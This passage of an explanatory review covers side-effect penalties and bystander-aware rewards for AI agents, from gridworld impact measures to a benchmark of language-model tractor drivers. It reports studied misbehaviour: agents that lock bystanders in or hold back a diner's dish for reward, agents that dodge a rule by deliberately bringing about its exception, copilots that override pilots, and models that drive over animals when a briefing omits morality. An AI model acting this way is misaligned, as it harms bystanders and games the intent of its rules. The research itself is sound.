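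Offsetting should therefore undo the damage without undoing the task. Krakovna and colleagues now prefer the inaction baseline, combined with a task reward that continues only while the task remains done. If an agent earns a reward on every step in which the rescued vase is intact, it has a reason not to smash the vase.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define when the agent is partway through a task. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing soon means a crash. A stepwise penalty would then not penalize the car for spilling its passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, a robot parked in the kitchen doorway when its task begins could keep blocking the cook without penalty, because she would still be stuck outside if it did nothing. The courteous car could also keep hindering another driver without penalty when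 it was compared with a car that carried on as before.

### The interference incentive

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a penalty from a simple assumption, that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. After the current task, the agent may receive an unknown future task i with probability F(i), starting from whatever state it has left behind. Each future task consists of reaching one particular state. Its value V_i(s) is γ^N, where N is the number of steps from s to that state. On each step before the current task ends, the agent gets an extra reward of

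r_aux(s) = β(1 − γ) Σ_i F(i) V_i(s)

The factor 1 − γ is again the chance that the current task stops at this step. An agent that breaks a vase gives up its reward for every future task that needs the vase.

It also gives up that reward if someone else breaks the vase. The paper therefore defines an interference incentive. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the extra reward, and let the baseline policy be the default course of action, such as doing nothing. If some other policy earns more than the baseline policy, there is an interference incentive. (This is narrower than interference in general. An agent that tramples someone on the way to its goal interferes with her, but the extra reward isn't what drives it.)

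The proof that the incentive exists uses two states, x₀ and x₁. The default action leads from x₀ to x₁, and no action leads back. Another action keeps the world in x₀. In the dish example, x₀ is again "dish there", x₁ is "dish eaten", and the agent can stay in x₀ by holding the dish back. In x₀, the agent has already reached the goal of future task 0 and is one step from the goal of future task 1, so the tasks are worth 1 and γ respectively. In x₁, task 1 is worth 1 and task 0 is worth 0.

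Both policies start in x₀ and collect the same reward there. After that, the default policy is in x₁ for good, and the interfering policy stays in x₀ for good. Adding up the discounted rewards from the second step onwards gives

- default: γβ × F(1)
- holding the dish back: γβ × [F(0) + γF(1)]

The agent gains by interfering whenever F(0) + γF(1) is greater than F(1). If the two future tasks are equally likely and γ is 0.9, the two sides are 0.95 and 0.5, so interfering nearly doubles this part of the reward.

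The condition rearranges to F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). At γ = 0.9, the incentive disappears only if tasks that need an eaten dish are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need an uneaten one, and at γ = 0.99, at least a hundred times as likely. As with the lock on the side room, a more far-sighted agent is worse for the bystander. Such an agent loses little by being one step away from the "dish eaten" state, since it can let her eat at any time, but it could never get the dish back once she had eaten it.

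### Ignoring what would have been lost anyway

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues run a second, imaginary agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. A future task now counts only as much as the slower of the two agents could make of it. In a world without chance, its value is

V_i(s, s') = min(γ^N, γ^N')

where N is the real agent's distance from the goal and N' is the imaginary agent's. In the sushi example, the imaginary agent let the diner eat and can never reach a world with the dish in it. Task 0 is therefore worth nothing whatever the real agent does. Holding the dish back now earns γF(1), or 0.45, and letting her eat earns 0.5.

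The general proof is that the minimum can never exceed γ^N', which the baseline policy earns on that task. No other policy can therefore beat the baseline on any task at any step, so none can beat it in total.

The 2020 paper tests this in a changed version of the restaurant, where taking the dish requires a longer route. An agent with the unfiltered reward took the longer route in every episode to keep the diner from eating, while an agent with the filter never took the dish. When a small neural network estimated the values instead of an exact calculation, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it. The researchers set β, the weight on the extra reward, as high as they could while the agent could still do its task. A lower weight might have removed the incentive to take the longer route, but it would also have weakened the protection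 for vases.

An agent with a penalty for irreversibility also passed the sushi test, but only because the penalty had no influence. The starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. In a second test, the agent had to move a box that it could not put back exactly as before. The penalty again had no influence, and the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck.

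The proof shows only that the penalty adds no motive for stopping people, and the task may still supply one. The sushi was worth nothing to the agent's task, but the corridor robot benefits on every trip from having the bystander out of the way.

### Chance and people who react

Real bystanders are not perfectly predictable. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a room with a vase. There is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock it over. The agent should not stop her if she comes, and should not break the vase if she doesn't.

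Suppose random events in the imaginary agent's world are independent of those in the real one, and its vase survives 90% of the time. If the real person is about to knock over the real vase, a future task that needs the vase is worth 0.9 to an agent that stops her and nothing to an agent that lets her pass, so most of the incentive to interfere returns. If both worlds share the same random events, the agent gains nothing by stopping her, and it loses the full 1 if it breaks the vase when she isn't coming. Reusing the random seed achieves this in a simulator. Outside a simulator, the agent would have to know whether this particular person would have knocked over the vase if the agent had done nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to achieve that.

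People who react to the agent raise a further problem, which Alexander Turner discusses in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. Turner calls an agent clingy if it prevents other people's effects as well as its own. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it, which she could not have done if the agent had left it in place. If the penalty includes her decision, the agent has a reason to keep her away from the vase, but if the penalty leaves it out, an agent that wants the vase broken can put it where she will break it.

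The second option, a penalty that ignores people's reactions, would excuse a lot. In the merging example, the other driver's braking was her own action, so the penalty would not count her delay against the car. Turner suspects that no neat formula can distinguish an agent that "makes H break a vase at gunpoint" from one that acts and then finds that a person has broken a vase for her own reasons.

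One reader of the essay objected that freezing people in place is a very large effect, so a penalty that includes their reactions might instead lead the agent to influence them less. That could well happen when the agent can do its job unnoticed. But if its task sets off a long chain of reactions, shutting one person in a room may be a smaller deviation than letting those reactions happen. An extreme case from the same discussion is an agent that deflects an asteroid. Everyone would have died if the agent had done nothing, so everything people do afterwards counts as a deviation from that baseline.

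### SafeLife

The worlds so far have at most a few dozen squares. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a much larger test based on the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has. The agent earns points for making or removing certain patterns, and its side effects are the damage it does to fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random and can spoil the agent's work.

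SafeLife 1.0 has no tasks with several agents, so its closest equivalent to a disruptive bystander is a spawner. Wainwright and Eckersley write that the best way to play one level with a spawner is to fence it in with crates and then do the task. The spawner has no interests, so containing it does it no harm. They also trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. Like the sushi agent that removed the dish, those agents tended to destroy spawners rather than let them make new patterns.

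Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single extra reward function, which a neural network produced from random exploration. On levels with spawners, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without the penalty and earned 11% more reward. On crowded levels without spawners, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. On an easy removal task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. When the researchers raised the penalty weight λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

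These results show that the method can work in worlds with billions of states, well beyond what exact relative reachability can handle, but they provide little evidence about bystanders. The side-effect score covers only green cells, so an agent could fence in every spawner on the board without changing the score, and Turner and colleagues state that they neither assume nor model another agent. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that language-model agents that did one another unreviewed favours often harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative existed. A general side-effect penalty would have to prevent such harm, but this finding does not show whether one could.

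### Whose options the penalty preserves

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can still do. That often protects other people by accident, because a broken vase is lost to everyone. This protection fails when the agent takes an option from somebody else but keeps it for itself.

The corridor robot can lock the bystander in the side room and keep the key. The robot can still reach every state in which she is somewhere else by letting her out. With γ_r = 1, relative reachability therefore gives no penalty. With γ_r = 0.99 and two extra steps to unlock the door, the reachability of each of those states falls by about 2%. If the robot destroyed the key, the penalty would be large, though the bystander is locked in either way.

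The diner's case is similar. With the inaction baseline, holding back her dish gave a penalty of 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 that the agent would incur for destroying something it could have kept. The 0.05 reflects the agent's small delay in reaching the "dish eaten" state, not her hunger. The baseline removed the agent's reason to take her food but would barely deter an agent that had another reason to take it. If the robot makes the cook miss her train, there may be no penalty, because the robot can still reach the same states.

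Attainable utility preservation does somewhat better with the lock, because it also counts gains. A clear corridor makes many of the robot's other goals easier to reach, so locking the bystander in changes how well the robot could achieve them and incurs an impact penalty. Whether this penalty is large enough to make the detours better than the lock depends on the baseline. At γ = 0.9, the detours carried a total penalty of 30 and the lock 12. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for its impact once, so the impact penalty has to exceed 18. At γ = 0.95, the detours total 60 and the lock still 12, so it has to exceed 48. Under the inaction baseline, the robot is penalized on every trip for as long as she is locked in, and the impact penalty has to exceed only 1.8 per trip at γ = 0.9 and 2.4 at γ = 0.95. This threshold never rises above 3, the penalty for one detour, however far-sighted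 the robot is. A continuing penalty also gives the robot a reason to let her out, which is a useful form of offsetting.

Designers can also change how much each option counts. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting each state, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, because people value some states far more than others. States in which the bystander can leave the room could then count heavily. But the robot would still measure how easily it could bring those states about, and it could do so at any time while it held the key.

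## Rewarding the agent for the bystander's goals and options

A penalty based on the robot's own options can miss most of what the bystander loses when the robot locks her in. A designer can instead include her prospects in the robot's reward, so that the reward falls whenever her prospects worsen.

### A price on the bystander's losses

Suppose that, in the corridor example at γ = 0.9, the bystander loses 5 per trip if she is locked in the side room and 4 per trip if the robot drives at her. The detour doesn't affect her. A loss of 1 on every trip has a discounted total of 10, so she loses 50 if the robot locks her in and 40 if it presses on. The robot multiplies her loss by a weight λ and adds it to its own penalty:

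| Response | Robot's own penalty | Bystander's loss | Weighted total | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock in | 12 | 50 | 12 + 50λ | 32 | 42 |
| Press on | 10 | 40 | 10 + 40λ | 26 | 34 |
| Detour | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The detour is best once λ exceeds 0.5. If the bystander doesn't step aside, the robot can't press on, and the detour is better than the lock once λ exceeds 0.36. The robot can therefore treat her decently while giving her losses only about half the weight of its user's.

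A more far-sighted robot needs only a slightly higher weight, because the bystander's losses add up over the same trips as its gains. For the detour to beat the lock, λ must exceed 0.48 at γ = 0.95, and the threshold never rises above 0.6. The threshold stays this low only if the robot looks as far ahead for her as it does for itself. If it counted just the first trip she loses, λ would have to exceed 3.6 at γ = 0.9 and 9.6 at γ = 0.95.

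The figures of 5 and 4 are invented. The methods below differ mainly in how a real robot would get such figures.

### Leaving the kitchen usable for the next person

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues represent other people's prospects by value functions V(s), each giving the return that somebody can expect from state s. The agent doesn't know who will come next or what she will want, so it has a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. While it works, it receives its ordinary reward r₁ multiplied by α₁. On the step that ends its task, it receives

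α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × F(s')

where F(s') sums up how others will fare from the final state s'. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients, and α₂/α₁ plays the part of λ. At α₂ = 0 the agent ignores everyone else, and at α₁ = 0 it ignores its own task.

F can take three forms:

- expected return: Σ P(V) × V(s')
- worst case: the lowest V(s') on the list
- losses only: Σ P(V) × min(V(s'), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

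The last form does not reward the agent for making anyone better off. To see how much the choice of form matters, suppose a robot has used the salt and three people are equally likely to need it next. Each step a person walks reduces their reward by 1.

| Where the robot leaves the salt | Steps for A, B and C | Average | Longest | Average, ignoring improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near A and B | 1, 1, 9 | 3.7 | 9 | 5.7 |
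| In the middle | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Where it was | 4, 4, 6 | 4.7 | 6 | 4.7 |

The first row scores best on expected return, the second on the worst case, and the third when only losses count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same split in a gridworld where six agents wanted to play with a doll. With expected return, the first agent left the doll near the majority. With the worst case, it left the doll where the furthest agent's walk was as short as possible. When only losses counted, it put the doll back exactly where it had been.

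They also tested the expected-return version in a simulated kitchen, where one agent cooks and another cooks afterwards. For comparison, one agent ignored the next cook, and another used a form of the future-task method, which assumes that the agent itself will do the next task. Each entry gives the extra steps for the first agent and then for the next one:

| Task | Ignores the next cook | Assumes the next cook is like itself | Considers the actual next cook |
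|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanuts | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the considerate agent takes one step to close the fridge so the remaining food doesn't spoil. In the peanut task, the next cook has an allergy. An agent that expects a cook like itself only wipes the kitchen down, while the considerate agent spends two steps disinfecting it. In the salt task, a tall agent that plans for another tall cook may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person takes longer to reach it. In the cookie task, the agent turns on the oven before it leaves, which saves the next cook two steps.

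The agent knew the next cook's value function in all four tasks, so the results show what the formula rewards but don't test how well a robot would guess what a stranger needs. A more serious limit for bystanders is that the other agents act only after the first one has finished, so the sandwich robot and the cook would never meet at the fridge. The formula scores only the final state, so a robot could block the fridge for ten minutes without penalty if it left the kitchen tidy. And because nobody can disrupt the agent while it works, it has no reason to avoid, contain or exploit anyone.

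### How much weight is enough

In a second gridworld, inspired by Minecraft, two agents went one after the other, and each needed the same key to enter a factory and make a box. With α₂ = 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not make its box. When α₂ was small but positive, the first agent returned the key on its way out, at almost no loss to itself. As α₂ increased further, the first agent began carrying materials to the factory for the second, and the two agents' average reward fell.

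We should expect this because the agent maximises the sum of both rewards when α₁ and α₂ are equal and there is no discounting. With a higher α₂, it will spend two of its own steps to save someone else one, so the sum can only stay the same or fall.

The formula can also reward the agent for ending in a state from which other agents can start their tasks, without estimating how well they would do. The bonus is then α₂ times the probability that the next agent can start. In one test, an agent collected a parcel from a locked mail room and had to leave the key somewhere. Two of the five other agents could reach the nearest place, four could reach a second place, and all five could reach the furthest. The agent chose the nearest place at α₂ = 1, the second at α₂ = 5 and the furthest at α₂ = 25. Choosing the second place over the nearest raises the share of agents who can use the mail room from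 40% to 80%. This adds 0.4 to the bonus at α₂ = 1, which doesn't justify one extra step, but it adds 2 at α₂ = 5, which is worth two steps.

A high weight on one agent can harm another. In a third test, agent 2 had a garden on the shortest route to an exit and lost 20 whenever somebody walked through it. Agent 1 walked through the garden at a weight of 0 and went around it at a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, it built a fence despite a penalty of 50, and agent 3 then had to take the longer route too. Keeping agent 3 out of the garden is worth 20 to agent 1 at a weight of 1, which is less than the penalty for the fence, but 200 at a weight of 10.

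### Separate policies for the task and for other people

Rother and colleagues deal with people who act at the same time as the agent. Their agent learns a task policy for each job it may have to do and an impact policy for each job somebody else may be doing. The reward for an impact policy is the change in the other agent's prospects:

I = V_j(s') − V_j(s)

Here V_j is agent j's value function. If the cook can expect a return of 15 while the robot stands at the fridge and 18 once it has moved, moving has an impact of 3. The robot has learned to make her dish itself, so it evaluates her position in the kitchen using its own estimate of V_j. This assumes that she cooks the way it does, an assumption that failed in the peanut and salt tasks.

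As written, the formula also leaves out the reward she has just received. When she serves her dish and earns 20, her expected future return drops from about 20 to 0, so the robot records a loss of 20. It would score higher by keeping her always about to finish. Adding her reward for that step to the formula fixes this. Rother and colleagues write that the agent trains on the second agent's reward, so their program may already have done something similar.

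When the robot is working, it blends the two sets of estimates:

Q = w × Q_task + (1 − w) × Q_impact

The weight w depends on the entropy of the task policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. w is 1 when the task clearly requires one action and 0 when all actions serve the task equally well. With several people present, Q_impact is a weighted average that gives most weight to those whose impact policies differ most from the task policy.

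A robot will therefore step away from the fridge while it waits for toast, but not when it is about to take out the cheese. In the corridor, the clearer the advantage of the lock, the less the bystander's loss would count. The method is good at finding favours that hardly set the robot back, but accommodation requires the robot to accept a loss.

In one test, agents had to reach part of a square area, and each also did better when the others were close to a second area. When the two aims aligned, agents with impact policies achieved a much higher combined reward than an agent that ignored the others. When the aims conflicted, an agent that averaged its two policies never reached its goal. An agent that weighted them by entropy did reach it, but performed worse than the one that ignored the others. With five agents, the entropy-weighted agent did slightly better than the one that ignored the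 others (p = 0.048).

Training on the sum of everyone's rewards worked best with two agents whose aims conflicted. With five agents, it served the others worst, because the combined reward was too complex to learn from. It also requires a separate network for every combination of tasks. With 35 tasks and five agents, that would be 35⁵, or more than 52 million networks, while Rother and colleagues needed 70.

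In the cooking test, one cook needed a carrot that only the robot could reach. The robot finished its own dish and then delivered the carrot. It completed its dish 4% less often than a robot without impact policies, while the other cook succeeded much more often, though still far from every time. Because the robot helped only after finishing its own dish, the test doesn't show whether it would give up the fridge while still needing it. The robot also had exact information about every other agent's goal. Rother and colleagues suggest weighting several impact policies by how likely each goal is, but they did not test this.

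### Preserving choices when the goal is unknown

A robot that meets a stranger in a corridor usually can't tell where she is going. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choices open to another agent, which they call the leader. They measured choice in three ways:

- discrete choice, the number of states the leader can reach in n steps
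- entropic choice, the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so that unlikely states count for less
- immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action

The helper's only reward was the leader's freedom of choice. In one gridworld, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open. With a long look-ahead n and a high discount factor, it did so, and the leader reached an apple on the other side. In another gridworld, the apple was in a dead end and the leader needed no help. A helper with the same settings kept out of the way. But a helper with a short look-ahead and a high discount factor stood in the entrance and shut the leader out, because a dead end offers few choices.

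The method worked better in two larger games. In a foraging game that required two agents to pick each apple, a helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice was about as useful as one rewarded for the leader's apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader from chasers better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, while being caught is a rarer signal.

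Entropy is a poor measure of a person's options when she knows what she wants. If a cook heads for the fridge with probability 97% and makes each of three other moves with probability 1%, the entropy of her next move is about 0.24 bits. If she has no idea where to go and all four moves are equally likely, it is 2 bits. A robot rewarded for this entropy could therefore raise its score by making her hesitate.

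Empowerment, in its original form, avoids this by asking how much control a person would have if she chose her actions to make that control as large as possible. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add it to the ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

The first test put a simulated person in the middle of a grid, with a heavy block on each side that the assistant could move. One assistant tried to infer the person's goal from two candidates. It always succeeded when the real goal was one of the two, but only 55% of the time when it wasn't, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, although the person needed 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6.

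Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a learned copilot that could not see the landing site. True empowerment took too long to compute, so they gave the copilot a bonus for the spread of positions that ten random continuations would reach. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. But when the bonus's weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because hovering keeps many future positions open and landing ends the flight. An agent with this bonus could also interfere when people sit down to eat or get on a train, since they give up options by doing so.

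Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach practical in larger worlds, including *Overcooked*. They train neural networks to recognise which future states tend to follow which human actions, and use this to estimate the person's influence without a simulator. They also prove that, with a long enough horizon, increasing this influence raises a lower bound on the reward people achieve on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, which resembles the random reward functions in Thorstad's objection, but a cook cares far more about some states of the kitchen than others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues similarly point out that empowerment may depend on features of the world that nobody wants to control.

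### Adding up everyone's options

All these helpers served one person. To protect a bystander as well, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, with equal weights. They used 110 new layouts in which each person had to fetch a key before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the other 48%. It also significantly raised the bystander's reward and significantly lowered the user's.

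The remedy helped about half the bystanders but left users worse off. Yang and colleagues report that the users' loss was statistically significant but not how large it was, which a designer would need to know. They also tried only one weight. In the corridor, giving the bystander half the user's weight was enough to protect her, and testing a series of smaller weights might show that most of her gain is possible with little loss to the user. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

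Another problem with a plain sum is that one person's gain can cancel another's loss. Suppose the user and the bystander can each bring about 8 different outcomes, or 3 bits each. If the robot locks the bystander in, she has only one outcome, or 0 bits. The sum still rises if the user ends up with more than 64 outcomes, or 6 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a total that limits such trades. For each person h, the robot considers every goal g she might have and estimates the probability V_h(g) that she could achieve it. Her effective number of options is

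X_h = Σ_g V_h(g)^ζ

With ζ above 1, reliable options count for more. Two certain outcomes give X = 2, while four outcomes that she can achieve only half the time give X = 1 at ζ = 2. The robot's reward at each moment is

U = −(Σ_h X_h^(−ξ))^η

with ξ at least 1 and η above 1. At ξ = 1, the sum inside the brackets is 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25 when both people have 8 options. If the robot locks the bystander in and the user's options double to 16, it is 1/16 + 1 = 1.06. Even a million options for the user would leave it above 1, so no benefit to the user can justify the lock.

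The robot has no task reward in this design. It makes the sandwich because people can achieve more when a robot does what they ask, and the cook's requests count as much as those of the resident who ordered the sandwich. Heitzig and Potham also have the robot assume that people expect the worst from it unless it has committed to something better, so it gains by making promises. If the robot has promised never to lock the side room, the bystander can safely use the room.

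The design depends on a world model that predicts what everyone could achieve, and no robot in a real corridor has one. Heitzig and Potham call their assessment cautious. They also try to reduce the risk from errors in the measure by having the robot prefer better actions without always taking the best one.

### Whose goals should count

Giving weight to other people's goals also rewards the agent for helping people who want to do harm. The children who blocked Robovie were trying to stop its patrol, and a robot that gave their goals a high weight would have stopped. Such an agent would also help a thief take the parcels. Methods that preserve people's options without considering their goals don't solve this, because they preserve the thief's options too.

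A designer can leave some goals out of the agent's reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a deer that wants to eat the vegetables. A negative weight on that activity could lead the agent to build a fence. They also warn that someone could use a negative weight to make an agent harm people deliberately. In the corridor, any λ below −0.2 makes the lock better than pressing on, because the robot then gains from her losses. Heitzig and Potham's total handles some of these cases without a list of bad goals, because it counts an arsonist's options along with those of everyone whose home would burn.

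People's rewards also have no common scale. If the robot records the cook's losses in minutes and the user's in seconds, equal weights will make the user's losses count sixty times as much. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by counting only probabilities of success, which lie between 0 and 1. But this makes reaching the fridge count as much as reaching her medicine.

### Wrong ideas about what people want or know

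Small errors in the robot's estimates can change what it does. In the corridor at λ = 0.4, with a bystander who doesn't step aside, the detour totals 30 and the lock 32. If the robot estimates her loss at 4 per trip instead of 5, the lock totals 28, so the robot locks her in. At λ = 1, it would make the same mistake only if it estimated her loss at less than 1.8 per trip. A higher weight protects her against underestimates of her loss, but it also makes the robot take long detours to spare people minor inconvenience.

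In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) examine errors about what a person can see. They gave a robot the same kind of considerate reward, but the human could not look inside closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The robot had taken utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. If it ignored the human, it put everything in the nearer cupboard, and a human who wanted the dishes lost 7. A considerate robot that assumed she could see everything put it all in the cupboard closest to her, which was where the dishes belonged. She lost nothing if she wanted dishes, but lost 1 if she wanted utensils, because she looked in their old place first. A robot that accounted for her limited view put each item back where she expected it, and lost 4 itself by doing so.

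The assumption did more harm in another test, where a sign warned of a wet floor. A robot that assumed the human already knew about the floor walked over the sign and knocked it down, and she slipped and lost 10. The same thing happened with the robot that ignored her. Counting her interests in the reward made no difference because the robot was wrong about what she knew.

In the last test, the robot closed a cupboard so that the human wouldn't find expired food, eat it and fall ill. Klassen and colleagues had written the human's policy by hand, and in that policy she ate the food. A real person might have checked the date and thrown the food away. A robot that relies on a crude model of someone can hide things from her for her own good. Klassen and colleagues call finding a realistic set of value functions an important open challenge, and suggest estimating them from people's behaviour.

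### Delaying the end and dodging the rule

When the reward counts other people only at the end of the task, the agent may prefer not to finish. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the cook's expected return from the final state, after weighting, is −50. Finishing on the next step gives a total penalty of 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, while never finishing gives 10. The robot therefore stays in the kitchen, and the cook, who can't start until it leaves, never eats. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if finishing is possible, every step has a penalty and γ is 1, because never finishing then has an infinite penalty. A designer who needs a lower discount factor could penalize the robot for the cook's losses as they occur, as in the corridor table.

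An agent can also avoid having to follow a rule, without breaking it, by deliberately bringing about an exception. A delivery robot that must give way to anyone in the corridor unless its delivery is late could dawdle until it was late and then push through. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. One example is a self-driving tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, falls behind and then speeds.

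Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent learn separate estimates for violations, exceptions, goals and reward. In strict order of priority, the agent minimises violations, then minimises its use of exceptions for which it is responsible, and then considers its ordinary reward. It is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The full version also allows an exception that arises while the agent is pursuing another legitimate goal, such as sharing energy with neighbours. This version behaved correctly in all six small test cases, while an agent that only maximised reward did so in one. The cases had no randomness and at most nine states each, and the designer had to label every goal and exception in advance.

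A weight on bystanders can have a similar loophole. If it applies only to people within five metres, the robot can avoid it by frightening them away. Heitzig and Potham define their total over a fixed set of people, so someone the robot has driven out of the building still counts. If the total covered only the people present, the loophole would be especially serious, because each person adds a negative amount and the robot's score would improve whenever somebody left.

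## Language-model agents that meet others in the way of a task

Most of the agents described so far learned by trial and error in the same kind of world where researchers then tested them. Language-model agents instead start with a large language model that a company has trained on text, conversations and many kinds of task. A user later gives the model a written instruction and some tools, such as an email account or the controls of a tractor. These models had mostly not trained beside the animals, neighbours and colleagues they met in the tests, so their behaviour shows what general training carried over to a new situation, but not what a model would learn from meeting the same bystander a thousand times. Researchers also have no reward function to inspect during the test. They can put a price in the prompt, but they have to measure how much weight the model gives it.

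### A pig in front of the tractor

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models treat animals in their way on a simulated farm. One model controls two tractors that fetch corn across a pasture with nine farm animals and nine wild ones. The model chooses which crop to fetch, and an autopilot steers. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model can drive over the animal without penalty, swerve (which usually uses 2 units of fuel), or leave the pasture (which uses about 12). The pasture also contains hay bales, which a tractor can flatten without penalty, and rocks, which use up 10 units of fuel and dent the tractor. Each decision goes to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier ones.

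The written briefing lists three things that count towards the crew's score: deliveries, teamwork and "morality", which it leaves undefined. It does not mention animals. A neutral version omits the morality score and two other phrases about acting morally. Each model played 30 shifts with each briefing. These are the shares of encounters in which it drove over the animal:

| Model | Briefing with morality | Neutral briefing |
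|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they understood the controls and could respond to a penalty. The last two have no reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, and Sonnet 5's reasoning was effectively off in its neutral run. In the other six, removing the references to morality raised the rate above 84%. Under the neutral briefing, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that "the briefing doesn't mention any penalty", and it drove on. A written goal can therefore leave out a bystander, just as a numerical reward can.

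Sparing the animals interfered little with the task. GPT-5.6 Terra killed three animals in 712 encounters and still brought in more of its own farm's corn than any other model, and no tractor ran out of fuel. But an animal that survives can block the next trip too. Terra's tractors met animals about 24 times per shift, and GPT-4o mini's five or six times. At the usual rate of fuel use, 24 swerves take about 40 units, out of 416 for the two tractors. An agent trained by trial and error to save fuel could learn that one kill prevents several later detours, as the corridor robot did with its lock. A fresh copy of a language model is less likely to learn this because it has no memory of the last trip.

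Brazilek and colleagues also varied the fuel needed to swerve from 1 to 8 units. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when swerving took 1 unit and 39% when it took 8, while Terra still spared about 95% at 8 units. A model that valued each animal at a fixed, positive amount of fuel would swerve whenever swerving took less than that amount. Sonnet 5's gradual rise could fit this rule if it valued species differently. But swerving took no fuel in about a fifth of cases, and some models drove over animals even then, which no positive value can explain. A single caring coefficient therefore describes these models poorly.

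### Four bullet points about driving

The instruction to act morally had a large effect only when the model could also reason before answering. Brazilek and colleagues switched reasoning off in two models:

| Model and briefing | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, morality | 4.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, neutral | 98.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini, morality | 5.4% | 60.9% |
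| GPT-5 mini, neutral | 91.0% | 98.3% |

Neither the instruction nor the reasoning had much effect on Haiku by itself. With both, Haiku considered what "a genuinely moral agent would avoid" when reasoning about a pig. Under the neutral briefing, it called the same pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Models that reasoned at greater length were not reliably gentler. DeepSeek wrote about 1,720 tokens (words or parts of words) per decision and Gemini about 1,029, yet the share of animals Gemini ran over was 16 times DeepSeek's.

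The moral instruction was also easily weakened. The briefing contained four bullet points, left over from an earlier version of the game, that didn't mention animals. They covered how the tractor moves, how it uses fuel, what happens to things in its path and how to message the crew. Sonnet 5 drove over 18% of the animals with these bullet points in the briefing and about 3% without them, while Gemini's rate was 39% with them and about 4% without. Most of the other models changed little because they were already close to 0% or 100%.

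To find the cause, Brazilek and colleagues tested more versions of the prompt on Gemini. A block of the same length about the weather and the radio channel left the rate at about 5%, so the longer text had not just made the moral instruction harder to notice. Putting back any one of the four bullets gave rates between 5.5% and 8.3%, so no single bullet was responsible. They suggest that the bullets as a group made the model answer as an operator following the machine's rules. This fits Gemini's reasoning, which mentioned morality in 65% of animal encounters with the bullets and 94% without them, but they acknowledge that their tests do not settle the question. Whatever the cause, engineers should test a moral instruction inside the complete prompt, because most of a working agent's prompt is likely to be about its job.

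### What animals can show about people

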